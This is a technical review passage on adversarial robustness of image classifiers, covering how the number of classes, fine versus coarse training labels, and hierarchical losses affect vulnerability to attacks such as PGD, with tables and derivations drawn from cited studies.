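| Classes | Distance of the boundary from the centre | Share vulnerable at latent distance 1 (%) | Median latent distance to another class |
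|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | at least 68.3 | at most 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.28 | at least 88.7 | at most 0.36 |
| 100 | 2.33 | at least 95.6 | at most 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | at least 97.8 | at most 0.20 |

For comparison, a latent vector of 100 numbers typically has a length of about 10. Going from two classes to ten nearly halves the upper limit on the median distance, but going from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by only a fifth. The limit is exact for two classes when the smoothness condition holds with equality. For more classes it is too high, because a space cannot be divided into three or more half-spaces. Fawzi and colleagues note that some earlier bounds had suggested the opposite trend, with attacks becoming less likely to succeed as classes were added.

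Real classifiers are far less robust than this limit allows. For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a quarter of pictures must be vulnerable to a perturbation one tenth as long as a typical picture. For a standard Wide ResNet, a perturbation 500 times shorter was enough, and for an adversarially trained one, 50 times shorter was enough. Moving from two classes to 1,000 divides the median limit by only 3.4, so the theorem can't account for most of the fragility.

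The smoothness assumption is also questionable. Under it, a smooth path of images can connect any class to any other, but a generator with a separate function for each class may not have such paths. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, extended the theory to such generators and again found a large gap between the theoretical limit and the best robust models.

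*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) computes the lowest possible error on a fixed set of pictures without using a generator. Two pictures of different classes conflict if an attacker could turn both into the same altered picture, so no classifier can be sure of getting both right. A linear program finds the lowest possible error from all the conflicts, and faster approximations give upper and lower bounds on it when there are too many conflicts.

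On the CIFAR-10 training set, with all ten classes, the lowest possible error is zero at L2 perturbation budgets of 1.0 and 2.0. The best models with proven robustness had error rates of 60% and 80% at those budgets. Having ten classes therefore does not make errors unavoidable on these images. However, a classifier could reach zero error by memorising them, so the result does not show that zero error is possible on new images.

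Dai and colleagues also used TRADES to adversarially train a network on just planes, birds and ships. At a perturbation budget where the best possible classifier would make almost no errors, the network's error rate was still around 60%, little better than the 67% expected from guessing. The gap between the network's error and the lowest possible error was much larger than in earlier work with two classes, and they suggest that robust training fits data less well when there are more classes.

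### Adding classes one at a time

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained nine networks on MNIST. One learned only the digits 0 and 1, the next learned 0 to 2, and so on up to all ten. Each network had 10,000 training images, divided equally among its digits. Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method fell as the number of digits increased, both in this experiment and in a second version that used every available image.

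MNIST suits this test because clean accuracy stays similar however many digits are included. The test's weak point is its one-step attack. Li and colleagues chose it because a strong attack might have hidden the differences, but the attack's failures do not show that the margins are large. A single step can also overshoot at high budgets. If the altered image then lands in a more or less arbitrary class, that class will be correct half the time with two digits and a tenth of the time with ten.

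Holding the total number of training images constant also has a drawback, because each digit has 5,000 images in the smallest task and only 1,000 in the largest. The experiment also always added digits in the same order, starting with 0 and 1, which look very different. Confusable pairs such as 4 and 9 came later, so the trend may partly reflect which digits were added.

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, ran a similar comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They used standard training and stronger attacks, including PGD and an L2 Carlini–Wagner attack. To reduce the influence of clean accuracy, they attacked only images the network had classified correctly. Robustness tended to fall as classes were added on all three datasets, though they acknowledge some "stochastic effects".

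Here the training set grew with the number of classes, from 10,000 images for two CIFAR-10 classes to 50,000 for all ten. In another experiment in the same paper, adding training data at first made standard networks less robust by this measure, and only much larger amounts made them more robust. Some of the apparent effect of class count could therefore come from the amount of training data. Li and colleagues kept the total number of training images constant, which makes that explanation less likely on MNIST, but not on the colour datasets.

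In Hu and colleagues' AutoAttack results, the same WideResNet design kept less than 0.5% accuracy at 2/255 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. By this rough check, having ten classes instead of 100 does not make a standard network robust. Margins could still differ between the two datasets, since both accuracies are too close to zero to show it.

In comparisons that include ImageNet, image size can differ along with the number of classes, and it has a large effect of its own. *From Attack to Defense* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) tested black-box attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with images 32, 32 and 224 pixels wide. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) kept the images' content and the classes the same and raised the width from 64 to 400 pixels. The mean squared change per input value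 that an attack needed fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another.

### Counting one wrong answer instead of all of them

A targeted attack succeeds only if the network predicts one chosen wrong class, so researchers can use it to change how many wrong answers count as a success without retraining the network or changing its labels.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted attacks on pictures from ten AI image generators (10 classes), vegetable seeds (15 classes) and dishes of food (30 classes). For each dataset and picture size, they used the most robust of 16 networks, which was nearly always an adversarially trained one. They measured how much each attack had to change the pictures to succeed on 90% of them. The table gives the length of the targeted perturbation as a multiple of the untargeted one, calculated from their mean squared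 errors.

| Dataset | Classes | Average target, 64 pixels | Average target, 400 pixels | Hardest target, 64 pixels | Hardest target, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI image generators | 10 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Vegetable seeds | 15 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Food | 30 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Limiting the attacker to a single wrong class made the attack about 1.5 to 2 times harder on average. This factor did not rise with the number of classes, and at 64 pixels it was about 1.9 with both 10 and 30 classes. The datasets differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the result fits the idea that wrong classes overlap and that most additional ones help an attacker little. It also agrees with Carlini and Wagner's older CIFAR-10 figures, in which the hardest target class required about twice as large a change as the easiest.

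The attack was a form of PGD that stopped at the first success, so a stronger attack might change these multiples. The multiples would have to be far larger for a standard classifier to withstand attacks at the usual budget, because most of its margins on CIFAR-10 are less than a quarter of that budget.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also argue theoretically for a small gap. In their proof, if each class takes up $1/K$ of the space of possible pictures, aiming at a particular class adds an L2 distance of about $\sqrt{\ln K/\pi}$, which is 0.86 for ten classes and only 1.48 for 1,000. The proof requires the pictures of a class to be spread fairly evenly through that space, but their measurements show that real classes are confined to a tiny part of it. With the measured values, the corresponding guarantee for untargeted attacks becomes a probability below zero, so the experiments are better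 evidence than the theorem.

### Changing the labels while the errors stay the same

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, varied the training labels and kept the evaluation task fixed. They chose one CIFAR-10 class, such as dogs, and trained a series of ResNet-18 networks. One network learned all ten classes. The others kept dogs as a class but merged some or all of the remaining classes into one called "other". The simplest had only two labels, dog and other.

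Qian and colleagues counted an attack on any of these networks as successful only if it made the network misclassify a dog as something else or something else as a dog. Making it misclassify a cat as a truck did not count, so the ten-label network was not at a disadvantage for having more possible wrong answers. They trained every network adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5, and repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes.

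In adversarially trained networks, merging ten labels into six made little difference to robust accuracy, but merging them into four or two raised it significantly. For networks trained on unmodified pictures, clean accuracy on the same dog-or-not task improved slightly with more labels. The experiment did not test those standard networks under attack, so its evidence on robustness covers only adversarial training.

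Class imbalance is another possible explanation for the gain. The "other" label covers 50% of the training images when there are six labels, 70% when there are four and 90% when there are two. A two-label network biased towards "other" would be more robust on the nine classes in that group and less robust on the tenth, dogs. A network that always answered "other" would score 90% on the full test set at any perturbation budget. Qian and colleagues balanced the two labels in a later experiment but do not describe doing so in this one. Reporting robust accuracy separately for dogs and for everything else would show how much of the gain comes from the imbalance.

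The later experiment kept all ten classes. Its method, ROBIN, uses ten adversarially trained networks, one for each class, and predicts the class whose network gives the highest score. Each network is trained to distinguish only two labels, but the final prediction can still be any of the nine wrong classes. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

| Network | Norm and budget | One ten-class network (%) | ROBIN (%) |
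|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | L2, 0.5 | 47.4 | 55.4 |
| ResNet-18 | L2, 0.5 | 61.5 | 63.5 |
| ResNet-18 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 43.9 | 44.7 |

ROBIN has ten times as many networks, which may explain much of its eight-point gain with the small network. Size is a less convincing explanation for the ResNets' gains, because a single ResNet-50 was hardly more robust than a single ResNet-18, but those gains are only one or two points. Qian and colleagues adapted their attacks to ROBIN, for instance by combining the ten scores with a softmax and attacking the combined model. However, they did not run AutoAttack, and nobody outside the team designed the attacks, so the improvement is provisional.

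A design that needed less compute used three networks. One separated animals from objects, and the other two identified the particular animal or object. Each network had at most six classes, yet simple attacks pushed the robust accuracy of the combination below that of an ordinary ten-class network. Each picture passes through two networks, and an attacker has to fool only one of them.

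## What finer training labels change

A classifier can learn to tell animals from vehicles by training on those two labels, or by training on "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck" and having its answers converted to "animal" or "vehicle" afterwards. In both cases, an attack succeeds only if it makes the classifier mistake an animal for a vehicle or the reverse, so any difference in robustness must come from what the classifiers learned from the labels.

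### An extra term in the loss

Let $c$ be the true fine class and $C$ the coarse class that contains it, and let $P = \sum_{j \in C} p_j$ be the total probability the network gives to $C$. Multiplying and dividing by $P$ inside the logarithm splits the fine loss in two:

$$-\log p_c = -\log P \; - \; \log \frac{p_c}{P} .$$

The first term is the coarse loss, and the second is a within-category loss, which depends only on how the network divides $P$ among the fine classes in $C$. Pirovano and colleagues derive this split for two coarse classes, and the same algebra works for any number of them.

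Suppose the coarse categories are animal and vehicle, and a network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for car. The fine loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. It is the sum of the coarse loss, $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105, and the within-category loss, $-\log(0.5/0.9)$, or 0.588. Most of the fine loss therefore comes from telling cats from dogs rather than animals from vehicles.

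The gradients show what each part does to the logits.

| Logit | Coarse loss | Within-category loss | Fine loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.056 | −0.444 | −0.5 |
| Dog | −0.044 | 0.444 | 0.4 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

On a picture of a cat, gradient descent on the coarse loss raises the dog logit, because a dog is also an animal, while descent on the fine loss lowers it. The within-category loss has zero gradient with respect to the car logit, but it can still affect the coarse decision indirectly, since all the logits depend on the same earlier layers.

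This indirect effect lasts longer than the direct one. If the probabilities move to 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, the coarse loss is 0.001, so the picture has almost no further effect on coarse training. Its within-category loss is still 0.69, so under fine labels the picture keeps changing the network's features.

Pirovano and colleagues suggest multiplying the within-category loss by a weight between 0 and 1, which would allow anything from purely coarse to purely fine training, but they leave this idea to be tested. Neither term of the loss includes attacked images, so we can't tell from the formula whether margins grow. That depends on which features the network learns in order to lower the within-category loss.

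### Which features finer labels add

Chen and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles. Its accuracy on clean test images was 98.42% after training with the two coarse labels and 99.20% with all ten fine ones, so the fine labels roughly halved the errors. The researchers think fine labels make the network learn more features. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where moving from 20 coarse labels to 100 fine ones raised coarse accuracy only from 85.04% to 85.05%.

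*Why Fine-Grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) is a theoretical study of networks that train first on one set of labels and then adapt to a coarse task. Under its assumptions about the data, a network learns only the common features well from coarse labels, but also learns rare ones from fine labels, which helps it classify hard pictures.

Some of the features that fine labels add are irrelevant to the coarse task. Wheels and paws are enough to tell vehicles from animals, but a network trained on fine labels must also tell cats from dogs. Pirovano and colleagues describe boundary redundancy as high when the fine task needs many boundaries that the coarse task does not. If the coarse classes are instead "cat or truck" and "dog or car", redundancy is low because the coarse task also requires telling cats from dogs. In small networks, fine labels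 consistently improved clean accuracy on a low-redundancy grouping and never did on a high-redundancy one. At intermediate redundancy, they helped only when training data were scarce.

Learning more features could make a network more or less robust. An attacker may have to alter several features instead of one, but the additional features may be easy to alter, like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found. In that case, the network becomes more accurate but also vulnerable in new ways.

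### Feature averaging

Finer labels clearly help in one mathematical model. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs with $d$ values that fall into $k$ clusters. The cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are mutually perpendicular vectors of length $\sqrt{d}$. Each input is one of these centres plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every value. The noise is about as long as the centre but is spread over all $d$ directions, so very little of it lies along any one centre.

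Each cluster is a fine class. About half of the clusters belong to the positive coarse class and form the set $J_+$, and the rest belong to the negative coarse class and form $J_-$. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Half of the neurons add to the score and half subtract from it, and the sign of the score is the predicted coarse class.

Li and colleagues follow gradient descent on the logistic loss, with coarse labels and very small starting weights:

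1. After the first step, every training example activates all the neurons on its own side, whichever cluster it comes from.
2. Each example pulls the neurons it activates towards itself, with a force that depends on how badly the network still fits that example.
3. The network fits all the examples about equally well throughout, so the clusters of a class pull with nearly equal force.
4. Every positive neuron therefore ends up pointing along the sum of the positive centres, and every negative neuron along the sum of the negative ones.

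Apart from a constant factor, the trained network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_+} \mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_-} \mu_j \cdot x\Big).$$

Li and colleagues use the term "feature averaging" for when a network learns only what the average positive and the average negative input look like. This is enough for nearly perfect accuracy on clean inputs.

An attacker can exploit the sums by changing the input slightly along every centre at once. To attack a positive input, they subtract a little of each positive centre and add a little of each negative one:

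$$\rho = -\frac{1}{k}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_+} \mu_j - \sum_{j \in J_-} \mu_j\Big).$$

With ten clusters, five positive and five negative, an input $x$ exactly at a positive centre has an overlap $\mu_j \cdot x / d$ of 1 with its own cluster's centre and 0 with the other nine.

| Quantity | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with its own centre | 1 | 0.9 |
| Overlap with each of the other four positive centres | 0 | −0.1 |
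| Overlap with each of the five negative centres | 0 | 0.1 |
| Positive neuron (sum of five overlaps) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Negative neuron (sum of five overlaps) | 0 | 0.5 |

The two neurons are now tied, so any further movement in the same direction flips the answer. Each overlap changed by at most 0.1, but the network added up ten such changes.

The centres are perpendicular, so the perturbation has length $\frac{1}{k}\sqrt{k d} = \sqrt{d/k}$. A CIFAR image has $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, so with $k = 10$ the length is about 17.5. The same perturbation works on every positive input, and its reverse works on every negative one.

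A network that keeps the clusters separate can resist perturbations of a length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, which is 55.4 here. This is larger than $\sqrt{d/k}$ by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, or about 3.2 for ten clusters. One such network gives each cluster its own neuron, which switches on only if the input's overlap with that cluster's centre exceeds one half. After the attack above, the input's overlap with its own centre is 0.9, so that neuron stays on. Its overlap with each negative centre is 0.1, so the negative neurons stay off. Li and colleagues call this arrangement feature decoupling.

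The ratio of 3.2 leaves out constant factors. Two centres are $\sqrt{2d}$, or 78.4, apart, so an attacker who can move inputs half that distance, 39.2, can move a positive and a negative centre to the same point. No classifier can label both correctly against such an attacker. For inputs at the centres, the best possible margin with ten clusters is therefore 2.2 times that of the averaged network.

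### The theorems behind it

The attack direction is the one that Vardi and colleagues found for nearly perpendicular training examples, but their proof covered only attacks on the training examples themselves. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, by Frei, Vardi and colleagues, replaces the single examples with clusters and allows far more examples than input values. It proves two things about inputs the network has not seen before:

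- A network with one neuron per cluster classifies almost all of them correctly and withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt{d}/8$.
- Gradient descent with infinitely small steps approaches a network that a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ defeats, provided each coarse class contains a fixed share of the clusters.

The second result holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a low enough loss. As in the earlier theorem, the trained network is about as fragile as a linear classifier, because it is sensitive to changes along all $k$ centres at once. When the clusters are tight, even the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is more robust, because changing its answer takes a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

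These theorems describe where training ends up after unlimited time, but not what the neurons look like. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that the neurons point along the class averages, and supported this with simulations. Li and colleagues proved the conjecture for a finite number of training steps in their own setting, which keeps the second layer fixed, whereas Min and Vidal let it train.

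### What cluster labels recover, and what they don't guarantee

Li and colleagues then change only the labels. The network now has $k$ outputs, each with its own small group of neurons, and trains on cross-entropy with each input's cluster as the label. Its coarse output is the total probability of the positive clusters minus that of the negative ones. Li and colleagues prove that the weight vectors in each group come to point towards the centre of that group's cluster, and that the coarse classification then stays correct on almost all inputs under perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

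When coarse labels put dogs and cats in the same class, a picture of a dog activates and strengthens the same neurons as a picture of a cat. Fine labels add a within-category loss that separates the two. The cross-entropy gradient at logit $j$ is $p_j - y_j$, and for a picture of a dog $y_{\text{cat}} = 0$, so the gradient at the cat logit is $p_{\text{cat}}$. Because this is positive, gradient descent lowers the cat logit and trains the neurons that raise it to respond less to dogs.

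The theorem's guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Its proof covers perturbations of up to $\sqrt{d}/10$, which is 5.5 for $d = 3{,}072$. With $k = 10$ clusters, the averaged network has a margin of 17.5 at the centres, and the guaranteed radius exceeds the averaged network's margin only when $k$ is above 100. The theorem also requires $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which for ten clusters would mean a $d$ of at least ten billion if the hidden constant were 1. A simulation with $d = 3{,}072$, $k = 10$ and 1,000 training examples provides better evidence for small $k$. Training on two labels produced averaged neurons, while training on ten produced separate neurons and a network that was more robust under PGD.

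Fine labels also permit fragile solutions. Li and colleagues construct one in which the neuron for cluster $j$ points along its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its coarse class. An input at the centre of cluster $j$ then gives output $j$ a score of $2d$, the other clusters in the same coarse class $d$ each, and the rest zero. The fine loss is almost zero and clean accuracy is nearly perfect, but the neurons still contain the class sums, and for large $k$ a perturbation of length about $2\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to make the network misclassify an input. Training on cluster labels gives the larger radius only because gradient descent from a small initialization avoids this solution.

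In further simulations, feature averaging persisted with 50,000 examples instead of 1,000, with centres that were not quite perpendicular, and with centres of unequal length. But it also depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights, and ordinary training often uses larger values for both.

The features can also be separated without finer labels. Min and Vidal do this with a polynomial ReLU, which multiplies a neuron's output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights, so a neuron that points between several clusters responds weakly to all of them. They conjecture that training then aligns neurons with individual cluster centres, and in their experiments on real datasets, shallow networks of this kind were much more robust than ordinary ones. On their synthetic data, Li and colleagues found that adversarial training with the coarse labels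 also moved the neurons towards separate clusters, but less completely than training on cluster labels did, and the resulting network was slightly less robust.

### How much of real fragility this could explain

In the model, averaging $k$ clusters leaves a margin of $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the length of a centre. A CIFAR image whose values are all at half brightness has a length of about 28. The Carlini–Wagner attack that Khan and colleagues ran on a cross-entropy network needed an average perturbation shorter than 0.194, less than 1% of that length. To reduce the margin to 1% of a centre's length, a network would have to average 10,000 perpendicular clusters, but a space of 3,072 values has only 3,072 perpendicular directions.

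Feature averaging in this simple form can therefore be only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues suspect that real networks combine features in more complicated ways, for example by merging many robust local features into one that predicts well but is fragile. They compare this to superposition, but results from the linear model cannot confirm that it happens in real networks.

Their test on a real network has a similar gap. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network, and trained those two layers on either two or ten labels. With two labels, the weights matched the average features of all five classes under their label about equally. With ten, each group of weights matched mainly its own class. CLIP features showed the same contrast. This is good evidence that averaging happens in the last layers of practical networks, but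 because the features came from earlier training, the result concerns margins between features rather than between pictures.

### Robustness tests on real pictures

Two experiments used whole networks trained on real pictures. In one, Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 100 fine labels of CIFAR-100 and combined its outputs into the 20 coarse classes. This method, which they call Fine2Coarse, was more robust on the coarse task than the same network trained on coarse labels.

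Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with either ten labels or two. The two coarse classes were odd and even digits for MNIST, and the first five and last five classes in the dataset's order for CIFAR-10. They attacked the networks with PGD over a range of budgets in the L2 and L-infinity norms. In every case, as the budget grew, the networks trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-class task than those trained on two.

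The two experiments complement each other because they use different kinds of coarse classes. The CIFAR-10 split groups planes, cars, birds, cats and deer into one class, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks into the other. This grouping is as arbitrary as dividing digits into odd and even. It separates cats from dogs and cars from trucks, so many of the boundaries between fine classes are also boundaries between the coarse classes. Fine labels improve clean accuracy most in this low-redundancy case. The coarse classes of CIFAR-100 mostly group similar things, so the Fine2Coarse result is more useful for anyone with a natural coarse task. Chen and colleagues found almost no change in clean coarse accuracy on CIFAR-100, though with a different network, so better clean accuracy is unlikely to explain the robustness gain there. It may explain part of the gain on the CIFAR-10 split, because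 a network that makes fewer errors on clean images starts with an advantage at every small perturbation budget.

Both experiments relied on PGD, and the way a network turns fine outputs into a coarse answer affects how well PGD works. An attack on the coarse task needs to maximise a coarse loss, because an attack can raise the fine loss without raising the coarse loss. In the earlier example, moving the cat picture's probabilities from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 raises the fine loss from 0.69 to 2.30 but leaves the coarse loss unchanged.

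Li and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking a coarse score, which they computed by adding the logits of the five classes on one side and subtracting those of the other five. Their theorem uses summed probabilities, and the two methods can rank the sides differently. For example, if one side has logits of 6, 0, 0, 0 and 0 and the other has five logits of 2, the first side has 92% of the probability but the second has the larger logit sum.

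Summing logits could bias the comparison in either direction. It may exaggerate the robustness of the network trained on ten labels, because the sum can be much larger than a single logit. If each of the five logits on the correct side exceeds its counterpart on the other side by 4, the two sums differ by 20. Cross-entropy then gives a gradient factor of about two billionths, which can round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and mask the gradient.

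Summing the logits loses much of the advantage that the theory predicts. Softmax lets the largest logit dominate, while a plain sum lets an attacker combine small increases in all five wrong logits. For ten clusters and an input exactly at a cluster centre, the shortest successful perturbations in the model are as follows.

| Features and coarse score | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|
| Averaged features | 17.5 |
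| Separate features, summed logits | 22.6 |
| Separate features, summed probabilities | approaches 39.2 as the logits grow |

The real gain could therefore be smaller or larger than the measured one. Running AutoAttack, or PGD directly on the difference between the two sums, would remove the doubt about vanishing gradients. Testing summed probabilities too would show whether the choice of score matters. The evidence that fine labels improve robustness on real pictures is provisional until someone runs these tests.

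Even if the gain is real, it is small compared with the usual perturbation budgets. All these networks had standard training, and finer labels may increase their tiny margins but do not make them robust at 8/255. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks could move the average CIFAR-10 image into any other class within the usual budget, including classes across a coarse-class boundary, even though the network was trained on all ten fine labels.

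Labels could also be made finer by marking an object's parts. Li and colleagues cite 2022 work by Sitawarin and colleagues, who made classifiers more robust by having them first recognise an object's parts and then use those parts to name the object. Part labels show where a network's evidence should come from, whereas a fine class label indicates only that some distinguishing evidence exists.

### Why tasks with more classes can still be easier to attack

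These results are mostly consistent with the finding that robustness falls as classes are added, because the experiments count different errors. When Sun and colleagues added classes to CIFAR-10, each new class also gave the attack another way to succeed. Fawzi and colleagues' theoretical limit tightens with the number of classes for the same reason. The fine-label experiments add training labels but don't change which mistakes count as errors.

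Training on fine labels can improve robustness on the coarse task even when the fine task is easier to attack. In a hypothetical example, a network trained on fine labels predicts the correct fine class for 30% of pictures under attack and the correct coarse class for 50%, while a network trained on coarse labels predicts the correct coarse class for 45%. The fine task is easier to attack (30% against 45%), but the network trained on fine labels is more robust on the coarse task (50% against 45%). If a network's coarse answer is the group containing its top fine class, every coarse error is also a fine error, so the network is at least as robust on the coarse task as on the fine one.

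The results of Qian and colleagues are harder to reconcile with Fine2Coarse. They also counted the same errors for every network, but found that networks with two or four labels were more robust than networks with ten. The most important difference is probably that they used adversarial training, where the attack in each training step raises the loss on the labels the network is learning. With two labels, dog and other, every training attack targets the boundary that the test measures. With ten, many attacks change the prediction from cat to deer or from truck to car, so the network has to use capacity to resist changes that don't count as errors in the test.

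Adversarial training may also make fine labels less necessary. In the cluster simulations it separated the features even with coarse labels, which left less for fine labels to add. The within-category loss would still take up some of the network's capacity. Pirovano and colleagues found that this drawback can outweigh the benefit of fine labels, even for clean accuracy, when a network is small relative to its data. Fitting attacked pictures usually takes a larger network than fitting clean ones, and Li and colleagues had to use ten times as many neurons for their adversarial training.

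Li and colleagues divided the classes into equal groups, so their comparison avoids the class imbalance that may explain some of Qian and colleagues' gain.

A direct test would train networks on either ten fine labels or two coarse labels that group them evenly, use both standard and adversarial training for each, and attack the coarse loss in all four cases. If the explanation above is right, fine labels would improve robustness after standard training, but improve it less or even reduce it after adversarial training. Comparing the standard networks would require small perturbation budgets, about 1/255 or 2/255, to show any difference.

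## Errors that cross broad categories

One-hot cross-entropy and robust accuracy both treat mistaking a beagle for a terrier the same as mistaking it for a truck, but such errors can have very different consequences. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a pedestrian for a car is far more dangerous than mistaking a car for a bus.

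A hierarchical adversarial example is an adversarial example that the classifier assigns to a fine class outside the true coarse class. For example, a perturbed image of a beagle qualifies if it is classified as a truck, but not if it is classified as a terrier.

When a hierarchy has more than two levels, errors can be graded by the height of the lowest common ancestor, the smallest category that contains both the true class and the predicted one, as in *Making Better Mistakes*. A more flexible option is to assign a cost to each ordered pair of classes, as in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018). Setting the cost to 1 for pairs in different coarse classes and 0 for all others gives the definition above. Costs can also depend on direction, so that misclassifying a pedestrian as a car counts but the reverse does not.

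### Where ordinary attacks land

When untargeted attacks cause errors, the wrong answer is in the right broad category more often than chance would predict. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues ran PGD at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network with standard training. The network misclassified every picture, but about 80% of its wrong answers were in the right coarse class, animal or vehicle, compared with 47% for wrong classes picked at random. On CIFAR-100, which has 20 coarse classes, 37% of the wrong answers were in the right one, compared with 4% for random picks. The rates for ordinary mistakes on clean pictures were similar, at 84% on CIFAR-10 and 34% on CIFAR-100.

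In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) found the same tendency when perturbations made on one network fooled another. Of the successful perturbations of dogs and their relatives, 84.6% led to another class in that group. The group has 130 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its size partly explains the high share. But 44.3% of the successful perturbations of hoofed mammals also stayed within their group, which has only 17 classes. The team used a very large PGD budget, 38/255, so that many perturbations would transfer.

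Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as a successful attack. However, these results don't show that coarse classes are safe, because PGD on the fine loss tends to move inputs toward the most probable wrong class, which is usually a similar one, and the loss doesn't require an error outside the broad category.

### An attack that has to leave the category

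To measure coarse robustness, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues use a worst-case targeted attack:

1. List every fine class outside the picture's true coarse class.
2. Pick one as the target, and start from a random point within the budget.
3. Run PGD down the loss for that target.
4. If the network now predicts the target, the attack has succeeded.
5. Otherwise, repeat with the next target. The picture counts as robust only if every target fails.

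The standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the two coarse classes was 79.73% under untargeted PGD and 0.00% under this attack. The network appeared robust only because untargeted PGD was not aimed at causing errors between the coarse classes.

The attack takes a lot of computation. A CIFAR-100 picture has 95 possible targets, so 200 steps for each can mean 19,000 gradient computations, and the team tested only 1,000 pictures. The attack can also miss errors, since it stops only when the network predicts the current target. For example, if the network classifies a picture of a beagle as a bus during the search for "truck", the error doesn't count.

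*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) describes an attack that targets whole categories. The attack takes the highest logit within each category as that category's score, then runs PGD on the cross-entropy of those scores. On iNaturalist-H, a dataset of 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree, it caused fewer errors than ordinary PGD, but the errors were more severe, on average 0.86 to 1.67 levels higher in the tree.

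### Adding a coarse term to the loss

An obvious remedy is to charge extra for probability outside the true category. With $p_c$ for the probability of the true fine class and $P$ for the total probability of its coarse class, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues define the hierarchical cross-entropy as

$$L_{\text{hCE}} = -\log p_c - \log P .$$

The fine loss is the sum of the coarse loss, $-\log P$, and the within-category loss, so this formula doubles the weight of the coarse part.

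Suppose two networks see a beagle, and the classes are beagle, terrier, truck and bus.

| Probabilities, in that order | Fine loss | Coarse loss | Hierarchical cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.916 | 0.511 | 1.427 |
| 0.40, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.916 | 0.105 | 1.022 |

Ordinary cross-entropy rates the two networks equally. The hierarchical loss prefers the second, even though it answers "terrier" and the first answers "beagle".

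Ma, Virmaux and colleagues used this loss in adversarial training. They compared two small flat ResNet10s (single networks that predict all the fine classes directly) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Loss in adversarial training | Coarse accuracy, no attack (%) | Untargeted PGD on the hierarchical loss (%) | Worst-case attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.57 | 77.97 | 77.44 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy | 95.56 | 81.12 | 22.34 |

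The new loss appears about three points better until it is tested against the worst-case attack, where it does 55 points worse. This may be because training taught the network to defeat the untargeted attack used at each step without moving the boundary between animals and vehicles. The drop is so large that another team should replicate the result. On CIFAR-100, the hierarchical loss did no better than ordinary adversarial training.

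Training on attacks aimed at random classes outside the true category failed in a similar way. On CIFAR-100, it raised coarse accuracy from 37.02% to 40.84% under untargeted PGD but lowered it from 24.0% to 21.0% under the worst-case attack.

Results for hierarchical losses can be misleading on clean images too. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that earlier methods of this kind lowered the average severity of mistakes largely by adding mild ones. If one network makes ten mistakes of severity 5, and another makes the same ten plus ten of severity 1, the second has an average severity of 3 instead of 5, although it makes every mistake the first one does. Average severity therefore needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

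### One coarse network and several fine ones

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues' own proposal changes the architecture. Their hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) design has one network that predicts the coarse class and a separate network for each coarse class that predicts the fine class within it. The probability of a fine class $y$ in coarse class $z$ is the product of the two predictions:

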